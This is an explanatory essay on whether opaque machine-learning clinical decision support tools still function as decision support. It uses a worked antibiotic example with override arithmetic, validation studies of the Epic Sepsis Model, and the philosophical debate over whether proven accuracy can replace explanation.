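# When a clinical AI tool's output cannot be checked or explained: is it still decision support?

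## What decision support means, and what an opaque output leaves out

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations for a decision about a patient's care. Examples include drug-interaction warnings, sepsis risk scores and suggested doses. The term implies that the clinician weighs the software's output along with everything else known about the patient, and then decides. Some newer tools that rely on machine learning don't fit this description well, because they give no reasons for their output and the clinician cannot check at the bedside whether it is right. The clinician can accept or reject the output but cannot assess it (the follow-or-reject choice). Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise concludes that the user can decide only whether to rely on the system. On one view,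 the tool has then made the decision and the clinician has only approved it.

Whether such a tool still counts as decision support is partly a question of definition, but the answer matters for regulation, responsibility and hospitals' safeguards against error. The US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation, on condition that professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations (HealthTech, 2017). According to *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, a professional who gives a diagnosis should be able to explain the reasoning behind it. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) ask how anyone can take responsibility for a decision that rests on a model they do not fully understand. A hospital that buys "support" also expects its clinicians to catch the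 tool's mistakes. If they have no way to do so, and also rely too readily on automated suggestions (automation bias), the hospital lacks a safeguard it is counting on.

The usual definitions of clinical decision support (CDS) leave decisions to people. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) quote a standard account by Musen and colleagues, in which such systems "do not themselves perform clinical decision making" but help others to judge better. Musen and colleagues describe three kinds of CDS: systems that fetch documents relevant to the case, systems that issue alerts, reminders or recommendations for a particular patient, and systems that arrange information so that a problem is easier to see, as a dashboard does. Opacity is mainly a problem with recommendations. A clinician can read and interpret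 a fetched guideline or a chart of kidney function, but a recommendation already contains a judgement, and the clinician needs to know what that judgement is based on in order to weigh it.

Older CDS worked from a set of rules. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) calls these systems knowledge-based: people write IF-THEN rules from the literature or from practice, and the software retrieves the patient's data, evaluates the rules and produces an output. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on treating infections, gave users extensive access to its rules. Each question it put to the physician was generated by a rule under consideration. Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, added a RULE command that displayed this rule in the programming language LISP, as a debugging aid. The team then realised that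 an English version would be useful to physicians, and wrote a translator. Later, a WHY command let the user climb step by step from the current rule to the goal at the top of the chain, and a HOW command let the user go down other branches.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by MYCIN's developers, describes this and reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a consultation system. The paper also acknowledges that MYCIN could display a rule but contained no information about the medical mechanism behind it, which was a particular problem for users who did not already know the rule.

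A learned model has no such rules to display. Its developers supply past cases, and a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the outputs fit those cases. A diagnostic model often has millions of these weights, and examining them would not help a doctor understand its reasoning, as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) point out in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Some learned models are readable, though. Developers routinely fit linear regression and decision trees to data, and Abgrall and colleagues count both as models that a person can follow from input to output. A rule-based system, meanwhile, is just as much a black box to the physician if the screen shows a suggestion without the guideline behind it. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* makes this complaint about CDS of both kinds.

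Some four decades after MYCIN, Shortliffe returned to the subject with Sepúlveda in *Clinical Decision Support in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a two-page JAMA essay listing what a system must offer before clinicians will adopt it. *Assisting Clinical Practice with Fuzzy Probabilistic Decision Trees* (Ambags, Capitoli and colleagues, 2023) cites the essay for the claim that black boxes are unacceptable in the clinic. *6 keys to improve AI for treatment choices*, Robeznieks's summary published by the American Medical Association, states the requirement more fully. The user must understand the basis for any advice, and the advice should respect the user's expertise and make clear that the system is there "to inform and assist but not to replace a clinician". This was the opinion of two physicians in 2018, and the field has not settled on it. Hildt describes a standing controversy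 between two camps, with little data on how explanations affect clinicians.

### Explaining an output and checking it

Users who are required to "understand the basis" of a tool's advice need to know why the tool produced an output and, separately, whether the output is right.

An explanation is an account of why the tool produced this output for this patient. A tool is opaque if its user cannot get one. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) defines explainability similarly, as what lets a person reconstruct why an AI arrived at its predictions. It draws a comparison with laboratory tests, where a doctor may know the general chemistry of a test without knowing why this sample gave this value. Similarly, a general description of a model does not explain its output for one patient.

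Checking an output means establishing, from evidence other than the output itself, whether it is right for this patient. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If software reports only that a way through exists, the user has to trust the answer, disregard it or solve the maze. If the software also draws the path, the user can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the software found it. Critics of explanation methods, as Hatherley and colleagues report, argue that an account of how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should believe the output.

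So an output can come with an explanation, with a means of checking it, with both or with neither.

| | The clinician can check it | The clinician cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | Antibiotic advice shown with the guideline rule that produced it | One-year mortality score with a list of its drivers |
| Not explained | Lesion marked on a scan | Cardiac-arrest alarm during an emergency call |

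A radiologist who sees a lesion marked on a scan can look at the spot and judge it without knowing why the software marked it. But to find out whether the software missed a lesion, the radiologist has to read the whole scan. Fok and Weld note a similar limit in the maze example, where a drawn path that runs into a wall does not prove that no path exists.

The mortality score comes with a list of its drivers, such as age, heart failure and two recent admissions. The clinician can confirm that the patient has heart failure, but cannot confirm at the bedside that the risk of death within a year is 40 per cent rather than 20. Even the outcome will not settle it, because a patient at either risk may live or die. The list can still be useful. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted hospital deaths among intensive-care patients from a very large set of recorded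 variables. A priest's visit turned out to be a strong predictor. A clinician who learns this has reason to be wary of the model, because its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. But the clinician still does not know whether this patient will die, since somebody presumably sent for the priest because the patient seemed to be dying, and that judgement may have been correct.

*How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System*, written by the developers, describes antibiotic advice that is both explained and checkable in two Swiss hospital systems. The prescriber selects the indication, and if there are several options, the screen shows them all with the rule for choosing each. The prescriber then chooses based on the patient's details, such as earlier microbiology results. The advice came from the local infectious-disease department's guidelines, which doctors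 already had as a booklet or PDF, so anyone can compare it with the original text. These checks show whether the advice follows the guideline and fits the patient's record, but not whether the guideline itself is good.

Hildt describes a neural network, tested with the emergency dispatch centre in Copenhagen, that transcribed live calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classed a call as a cardiac arrest. It gave no reasons for the alert, and in Hildt's view the dispatchers had no way to determine whether it was right. This is slightly too strong, since a dispatcher can always ask the caller again whether the patient is breathing. But the alert did not identify anything in the call for the dispatcher to follow up, and extra questions take time that a patient in cardiac arrest does not have.

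The table's columns are therefore the ends of a scale. Fok and Weld treat checking as a matter of degree that depends on the task, the user's knowledge and the effort the check takes. A check that takes as long as doing the work from scratch saves the clinician no time.

To check an output, a clinician also has to know what it means, which is harder than it sounds. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a rapid decline in kidney function, among models built to predict it. Most of the developers claimed to follow one widely accepted definition, but most of their versions left out urine output, the component that best predicts how patients fare. A doctor who reads "high risk of acute kidney injury" may therefore look for a different condition from the one the model predicts.

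### Three sources of opacity

Hildt, following Jenna Burrell, classifies opacity by its cause. A company may keep its algorithm secret, the user may lack the training to understand an algorithm that is open to inspection, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its designers. In each case, clinicians on the ward get an output without an explanation, but the remedies differ. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* holds that regulation can reduce secrecy and education can make up for missing training, while complexity is inherent in machine learning.

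The US has recently weakened its disclosure rules for predictive tools. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered such a tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, the population it was meant for, the data it learned from and how well it performed. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) likened these "model cards" to a nutrition label. In October 2026 ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, eliminated them (Pennic, 2026) in a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that takes effect around the turn of the year. A hospital can still ask a vendor for the same information before it buys, but this would not explain an individual patient's result, because all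 31 attributes described the tool in general.

Lack of training matters most for tools whose workings are open in principle. A ward doctor may not be able to read a logistic regression that a statistician would easily understand. Patients who answered the survey in *Is accuracy enough?* were also concerned that staff might not sufficiently understand the AI systems they use.

Opacity caused by a model's complexity is the hardest kind to remove. Hatherley and colleagues, following Anders Søgaard, distinguish two forms of it. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's weights. Tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the cases, can alter the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, because the model has more parameters than a person can hold in mind. A clinician puzzled by a recommendation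 faces inference opacity, which would remain even if the vendor published every weight.

### An antibiotic recommender in three versions

The running example is an invented tool that advises whether a patient needs a broad-spectrum antibiotic, yes or no. A hospital patient has a urinary infection and is stable, so the doctor has time to look things up. The doctor has to choose between a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which acts on fewer kinds of bacteria, and a broad-spectrum one, which acts on many. If the bacterium resists the narrow drug, treatment fails until someone changes the drug. Needless use of the broad drug encourages resistance and kills more of the body's harmless bacteria. A urine culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacterium and tests drugs against it, would largely settle which drug to use, but it usually takes a couple of days and the doctor has to prescribe now.

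Version A shows only the verdict, "Broad-spectrum: yes". It does not define "need", which could mean that the bacterium probably resists the narrow drug or that the hospital's guideline calls for the broad one.

Version B runs on the same learned model and gives the same output, with three additions. It lists the inputs the model used, such as age, temperature, kidney function and recent prescriptions. It flags missing data, such as culture results from the patient's previous hospital. It also ranks the factors that affected the output, with a course of antibiotics last month at the top. The doctor can now notice that the prescription list is out of date, or that the missing cultures are the ones that matter.

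Version C sets out the evidence for and against each option but gives no verdict, so the doctor has to work out the yes or no unaided. A culture from last year that grew a bacterium resistant to the narrow drug might favour the broad one, while the patient's stable condition and a more recent culture that grew a susceptible strain might favour the narrow one. Version C also shows the relevant passage of the guideline and the earlier culture reports, each of which the doctor can open and read.

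## What a clinician can do with a recommendation that gives no reasons

The doctor treating the urinary infection has already chosen the narrow-spectrum drug when version A displays "Broad-spectrum: yes". The screen shows nothing else about this patient. The doctor can rely only on their own judgement and whatever they know about how often the tool is right.

The doctor's answer is no and the output is yes, so exactly one of them is wrong. If the output had also been no, the doctor would have felt reassured, although both answers could have been wrong. Two colleagues who disagreed would compare reasons, and one of them might turn out to have missed something. Version A gives no reasons, so the doctor can only choose between the two answers. Funer and Wiesing (2024) make the general point in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that a physician who cannot assess whether an output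 suits the individual patient cannot validate it. "Disagreement" here means only that the output differs from what the clinician would have done, and does not imply that the software holds a view. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use the word this way in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

### Counting 1,000 patients

As an invented example, suppose the doctor gives the right answer for 80 per cent of patients and version A for 85 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the tool is, and that giving the broad drug needlessly is as bad as giving a narrow drug that fails. Both are then right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 per cent of cases. The other combinations can be calculated the same way.

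| Out of 1,000 patients | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 680 | 120 |
| Doctor wrong | 170 | 30 |

The doctor and the tool agree on 710 patients, including those where both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Their shared answer is right for 680 of the 710 (96 per cent), so agreement is useful to a doctor who is right only 80 per cent of the time alone. But the other 30 patients get the wrong drug, and nothing prompts anyone to look again. Pozzi and colleagues, following Rosenbacke, call this "false confirmation" and point out that it can strengthen a clinician's belief in a mistake.

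The doctor and the tool disagree on 290 patients, and the tool is right about 170 of them, or 59 per cent. A doctor who cannot tell the 170 from the 120 does best by following the tool every time. This gets 850 patients right, the same number as the tool alone, so the doctor adds nothing. Rejecting the output every time gets 800 right, the same number as the doctor alone. If the doctor overrides the tool at random, accuracy falls by half a percentage point for each tenth of the disagreements overridden.

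The rule changes if one mistake is much worse than the other. For a patient close to septic shock, a doctor might sensibly give the broad drug whenever either the tool or their own judgement favours it. But this is still a fixed rule, and a computer given both answers could apply it.

### What overriding has to achieve

The result depends on the doctor being unable to tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose instead that the doctor sometimes can. Let s be the share of the tool's errors that the doctor overrides in the 120 cases where only the doctor is right, and let f be the share of correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overrides in the 170 cases where only the tool is right. The accuracy of the two together is then

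0.68 + 0.17(1 − f) + 0.12s.

The first term covers patients for whom both the doctor and the tool are right. The second covers those for whom only the tool is right and the doctor accepts its answer, and the third those for whom only the doctor is right and overrides the tool. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.2, the total is 0.68 + 0.136 + 0.084 = 90 per cent, better than either the doctor or the tool alone. A doctor who always overrode the tool correctly (s = 1, f = 0) would reach 97 per cent. In the remaining 3 per cent of cases both are wrong, so no disagreement reveals the error.

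Overriding helps only if 0.12s is larger than 0.17f, so s must be more than about 1.42 times f. If the tool's and the doctor's errors are independent, this threshold is the tool's odds of being right (0.85/0.15, or 5.67) divided by the doctor's (0.80/0.20, or 4). The threshold rises quickly as tools improve. With a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same doctor would have to override wrong outputs nearly five times as readily as right ones for overriding to correct as many errors as it introduced.

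Reasons matter here because they can raise s without raising f, but the doctor's own knowledge can do the same. For example, the doctor may know that the patient took antibiotics abroad last month, which the hospital record does not show. This knowledge is hard to use with Version A, which does not list its inputs, because the doctor cannot tell whether the recommendation already accounts for the antibiotics.

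Knowing where a tool tends to fail would also help. If its developers had tested version A only on patients without urinary catheters, a doctor could discount its output for a patient who has one. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned AI tool, which none of them had used, for assessing risk during labour from the fetal heart rate and other clinical factors. The clinicians wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity, what population the researchers had studied, and under what circumstances it did not work. They also wanted to judge the evidence themselves instead of taking someone's word that the tool was reliable.

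The same interviewees expected to keep final responsibility. One obstetrician said that if a case went to court, "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay'". That expectation is hard to reconcile with the count above. If the tool is more accurate than the clinician and its errors are undetectable, patients are best served when the clinician follows it every time, but the clinician is then responsible for decisions they contributed nothing to.

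Clinicians are also under pressure not to override at all. Funer and Wiesing argue that it is easier to agree with an AI recommendation than to disagree with it, since someone who disagrees often needs more and better evidence than went into the recommendation. In the formula, this pressure lowers both f and s and moves the result back towards 85 per cent. Funer and Wiesing accept that proven benefit to patients can justify limiting a physician's discretion, but they insist that a physician may depart from a recommendation if there are arguments that it is not the best for this patient. With version A, the physician has to supply all of those arguments.

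How large s and f are in practice is a question for experiments in which researchers plant known errors.

### When the tool and the clinician make the same mistakes

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A doctor and a tool that read the same record will often be misled by the same missing information. Suppose the doctor is still right 80 per cent of the time and the tool 85 per cent, but both are wrong on 100 of 1,000 patients, instead of the 30 expected if their errors were independent.

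| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 750 |
| Only the tool right | 170 | 100 |
| Only the doctor right | 120 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 100 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 96% | 88% |
| Best possible joint accuracy | 97% | 90% |
| s/f needed for overriding to help | 1.42 | 2 |

Agreement is now more common and is weaker evidence. A doctor who assumes independence will be too confident in it and could not discover the mistake from version A's output.

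The Epic Sepsis Model is a real example of this. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's record software serves 54 per cent of US patients, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). The first version of the model, released in 2018, gave each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. This version was a form of logistic regression, and it was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary rather than because it was complex.

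Researchers grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its first version. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the university's researchers got 0.63 when they tested that version on close to 40,000 hospitalisations and removed the alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. One of them traced the gap to Epic's dating the onset of sepsis from when a clinician ordered antibiotics or laboratory work. The model had therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis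 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies of this version, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Any of these orders suggests that somebody already suspects sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model on progressively earlier predictions.

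| Predictions counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before clinicians had ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians had acted on any suspicion, then, the model did no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of its inputs, which included antibiotics. But they also built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders in it, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from having to predict earlier with less data. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, and the extra loss suggests that the model had been relying on clinicians' own suspicions, as reflected in their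 orders.

If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the score rises partly because of that order, the doctor would take the higher score as confirmation and so count the same suspicion twice. The doctor could notice this if the display listed the antibiotic order among the reasons for the score, but not from the score alone.

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many small decision trees, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems after each had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered it by no more than 0.03 at any site. When the model flagged a case before clinicians did, its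 median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. But at a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

This improvement does not show that the new model's errors are independent of clinicians' errors. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, so they did not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. A second, independent source would be most useful for those patients. Clinicians were also receiving the alerts during the study, so some alerts may have prompted the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The researchers acknowledge both limits and note that sepsis rates did not rise after the switch.

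*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by testing the new version at three Boston-area hospitals while staff could not see its scores. Across 31,951 hospitalisations, the AUROC was 0.86 when calculated from the highest relevant score for each stay, but 0.62 when calculated from hourly predictions. False alerts per true alert rose from about 6 to about 24. The hourly figure is closer to what a clinician faces, since nobody on the ward knows which score will be the patient's highest. These hospitals had not tuned the model. Wong and colleagues, whose sites had, found 0.75 to 0.85 on a similar measure. In either case, a clinician who uses the headline accuracy to decide how much weight to give an alert may be relying on a figure that describes whole stays rather than individual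 predictions.

### Whether the choice is really to follow or reject

Critics of the follow-or-reject argument can accept its arithmetic and still object that clinicians rarely face such a stark choice, partly because they know when they are unsure. Suppose the doctor feels sure about 600 of the 1,000 patients and is right about 95 per cent of them, but is right about only 57.5 per cent of the other 400. That makes 800 right answers. If the doctor instead follows version A for the 400 unsure cases, and version A is right 85 per cent of the time in both groups, the total rises to 570 + 340 = 910. The doctor then does six percentage points better than version A alone, without knowing the reasons for its output.

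This gain is easily lost, however. If the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time whether sure or not, the same policy yields 82 per cent, which is worse than following the tool throughout. The gain can also disappear if the tool is less accurate for the patients about whom the doctor is unsure. Suppose the tool is right for 95 per cent of the patients about whom the doctor is sure and 70 per cent of the rest, which still averages 85 per cent. The policy then gives the right answer for 570 + 280 = 850 patients, the same number as following the tool throughout.

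A clinician can also weigh a bare output as they would a laboratory result. Suppose the doctor puts the chance that this patient needs the broad drug at 20 per cent. A yes from a tool that is right 85 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, multiplies the odds by 5.67 and raises the chance to 59 per cent. A doctor who started at 5 per cent would end at 23 per cent and could reasonably stay with the narrow drug. This is a serious reply to the follow-or-reject argument, because the doctor needed only the tool's track record to weigh its output with other evidence. But the calculation assumes that the tool adds something to what the doctor already knows. If both estimates rest on the same temperature chart, the doctor has again counted the same evidence twice, and cannot find this out from version A.

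A tool that reported a probability would help more. Version A displays the same "yes" whether the model's estimate is 55 per cent or 97 per cent. A doctor with good grounds for the narrow drug could override the tool at 55 per cent but should hesitate to do so at 97. The probability has to be calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of patients given a probability of 70 per cent do need the recommended drug. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100 and can look like a probability, but Tuttle and colleagues note that it is not an absolute probability of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a doctor who moved between the two could not assume that a 30 meant the same thing in both.

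Treatment advice often has several parts, and a clinician can accept only some of them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied this with a reconstruction of the AI Clinician, a well-known model trained on past intensive-care records. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians from one US academic hospital system each treated four real cases on screen while thinking aloud. The first case came with no AI advice and the second with a plain text recommendation. The third added a chart of the patient features behind the model's classification, and the fourth a ranking of five possible treatments with how often clinicians had chosen each. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians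 had done.

Participants who saw the recommendation made exactly that choice about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent of the time among those who had not seen it. The charts did not change that rate, though the feature chart in particular made people rate the advice as more useful. From the recordings, the researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups. Seven ignored the advice throughout, although it made some of them doubt themselves. Three either accepted all of it or dismissed it, and accepted it mainly when they were unsure. Two accepted at least some of it every time. The largest group, of twelve, did what the study calls negotiating, such as accepting the fluids but refusing the vasopressor, or agreeing with the plan but changing the dose. One clinician proposed starting with fluids and adding the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

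So clinicians do accept parts of a recommendation without following all of it. It is unclear how far this carries over to version A. The AI Clinician recommended doses of two treatments over a four-hour period, and two of the three displays included explanatory charts, whereas a single yes or no has no parts to accept separately. The study also could not show that negotiating was good for patients, because nobody knew the right treatment in these cases. A clinician who takes half of a recommended combination ends up with a different combination, which the model may have rated lower. With advice on the screen, participants matched the choice of most senior physicians 50 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without it, though the sample was too small to settle whether this difference was more than chance. When participants who saw the advice departed from that choice, they seldom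 chose the model's full recommendation.

Eleven of the 24 said they would gather more information, an option the experiment did not offer. They would raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, or scan with a bedside ultrasound. One said that if they disagreed with the AI over fluids, they would go to the patient's room and do both before deciding on a volume. Such tests can resolve a disagreement on its merits even if the tool is completely opaque, provided a suitable test exists and there is enough time to do it.

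### What philosophers advise when the two disagree

Some philosophers think that the clinician should usually defer to the tool. Pozzi and colleagues trace this view to Grote and Berens (2020), who imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. Grote and Berens admit that it is hard to know how much weight to give the algorithm when nobody can see how it reached its result, but they reason that its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts, so deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice". Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a practitioner who takes seriously the duty to believe what the evidence supports will align with a superior system. This worries them because the practitioner would then violate central tenets of patient-centred medicine.

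The count of 1,000 patients supports deference as long as the doctor cannot detect errors and the 85 per cent figure holds on the doctor's own ward. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that such figures usually hold, because published claims about AI accuracy are often inflated. They add that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment, and that a doctor who defers may be unable to tell the patient why the treatment was chosen.

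Laws and professional guidelines emphasise the clinician's power to reject a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. Pozzi and colleagues object that provisions like this do not specify when a clinician should do so. In the terms used above, permission to override does not raise s relative to f. They add that overriding can also do harm, but their example comes from outside medicine. In 2015, a roller coaster crashed at the Alton Towers theme park after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They found little research on patients harmed because a clinician rejected correct AI advice.

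A third suggestion is to treat the tool as a colleague offering a second opinion. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility for what they decide, but Kempt and Nagel (2022) think neither is possible with an AI system, so they reject the comparison. They instead propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give an opinion if the system's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge.

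This would work well in the running example, on favourable assumptions. Suppose a second doctor, also right 80 per cent of the time and independent of both the first doctor and the tool, decides all 290 disputed cases. That doctor gets 232 of them right, which raises the total to 912 out of 1,000. The second doctor needs to be right in more than 59 per cent of the disputes to do better than following the tool every time. A doctor who trained in the same place as the first and read the same notes may not manage that, because the disputed cases include every patient whom the first doctor got wrong and the tool got right.

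The rule takes up a second doctor's time for 29 per cent of patients. Pozzi and colleagues add that some conditions do not allow the delay and that, where there are more than two treatments to choose from, the second doctor may propose yet another. They also criticise the rule for treating agreement as safe. The rule would not help the 30 patients for whom the doctor and version A are both wrong, or the 100 if their errors overlap.

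They propose treating the output as one more piece of evidence and a prompt to think again, rather than asking whether the clinician or the tool should win. In their hypothetical example, a tool recommends full-dose blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The doctor, who knows that the patient has bled before and is worried about it happening again, prefers to monitor without medication. The doctor might reconsider and settle on a short course of treatment. In other cases, a clinician might repeat a test, postpone treatment until the diagnosis is clearer, or refer the patient to a specialist.

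On Pozzi and colleagues' account, the sensible response depends on what the disagreement is about. The tool may lack evidence that the doctor has, it may weigh the same evidence differently, or its recommendation may reflect a different view of which risks are worth taking. They concede that opacity complicates this kind of deliberation, and the problem is severe in version A. Because version A leaves "need" undefined, the doctor cannot tell whether more information about the bacterium would settle the matter. More information would help if the output is a prediction of resistance, but might be irrelevant if the output applies the hospital's guideline. Since the patient is stable, the doctor can still telephone the previous hospital for its culture results, or start the narrow drug and review the patient the next day. Either step might show which drug is right, but the doctor would have to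 take it without knowing what caused the disagreement.

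## Whether proven accuracy can replace reasons

Suppose a large trial had shown that patients with urinary infections do better when their doctors follow version A. The tool would still give no reasons, but the doctor would have a good argument for following it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two positions on whether that argument is enough. On the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque tool's output once the tool has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the tool produced the output.

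The two views are incompatible, but both could be wrong, because a clinician might need something besides validation that isn't an explanation, such as a way to check the output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether explanations are necessary and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

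### The case for relying on validation

The Validation View starts from ordinary medical practice. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure how it works. The mechanisms of paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery for obesity are also partly unclear. Doctors use these treatments because there is evidence that they work.

Blackman and Veerapen treat the philosopher Alex John London as the leading advocate of the view that proven accuracy can replace reasons. London argued in 2019 that opaque decisions are common in medicine because knowledge of the causes of disease is so incomplete, and that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain their results. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to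 return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar case from other authors, in which doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to prevent abnormal heart rhythms. The treatment made sense given how the drugs worked, but it increased deaths from those rhythms. In both cases, doctors could have given patients plausible reasons for the treatment.

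London also argues that preferring a less accurate tool puts patients at risk. Suppose the hospital could replace version A, which is right for 85 per cent of patients, with an explainable tool that is right for 82 per cent. If the doctor always followed the tool, the replacement would give 30 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients. But explanations are meant to help the doctor decide when not to follow it. If, as in the earlier example, the doctor overrode 70 per cent of the wrong outputs they disagreed with and 20 per cent of the right ones, the doctor and the explainable tool would together be right for 89 per cent of patients. So London's argument is decisive only if explanations don't help clinicians to catch errors. Blackman and Veerapen cite recent findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

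Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance and may lower it. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all the algorithms that could do a given task, and the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set. The argument holds for the best algorithms that could exist, but a hospital has to choose among the ones it can buy. Developers choose a model using limited data, and a wider choice gives them more chances to pick one that fits the quirks of those data. They reply that developers can guard against this by testing a model on data withheld from training. Such testing helps, but it doesn't show that the opaque product on offer is better than an explainable one.

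Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to say what makes it reasonable to trust an opaque tool. On their account, which they call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, and they can judge its reliability from four indicators:

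- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis shows that the results reflect the core of the model and are not artefacts of how somebody built it.
- Similar systems have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts in the field have assessed it.

None of these requires anyone to follow the computation.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation cannot replace this evidence. Developers often explain an opaque algorithm by building a second one that describes how the first works. The user then needs a reason to believe the description, which may leave out variables that mattered. A third algorithm that explained the second would raise the same question, so somebody eventually has to test whether the explanations are accurate. This argument applies to explanations added to an opaque model and has less force against a short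 decision tree, which a clinician can read directly.

### What a clinician still has to justify

Defenders of the Explanation View have several arguments, some better than others. Holm's starts from evidence-based medicine, which asks clinicians to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's values. Clinicians have to fit a tool's output into a fuller picture of the patient and justify the result, so Holm thinks it appropriate that they have the means to do so. Accuracy, however high, also can't settle whether a treatment is right for a patient, because that depends partly on what the patient cares about. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, for whom a treatment would be very bad because it would stop her doing something she values highly.

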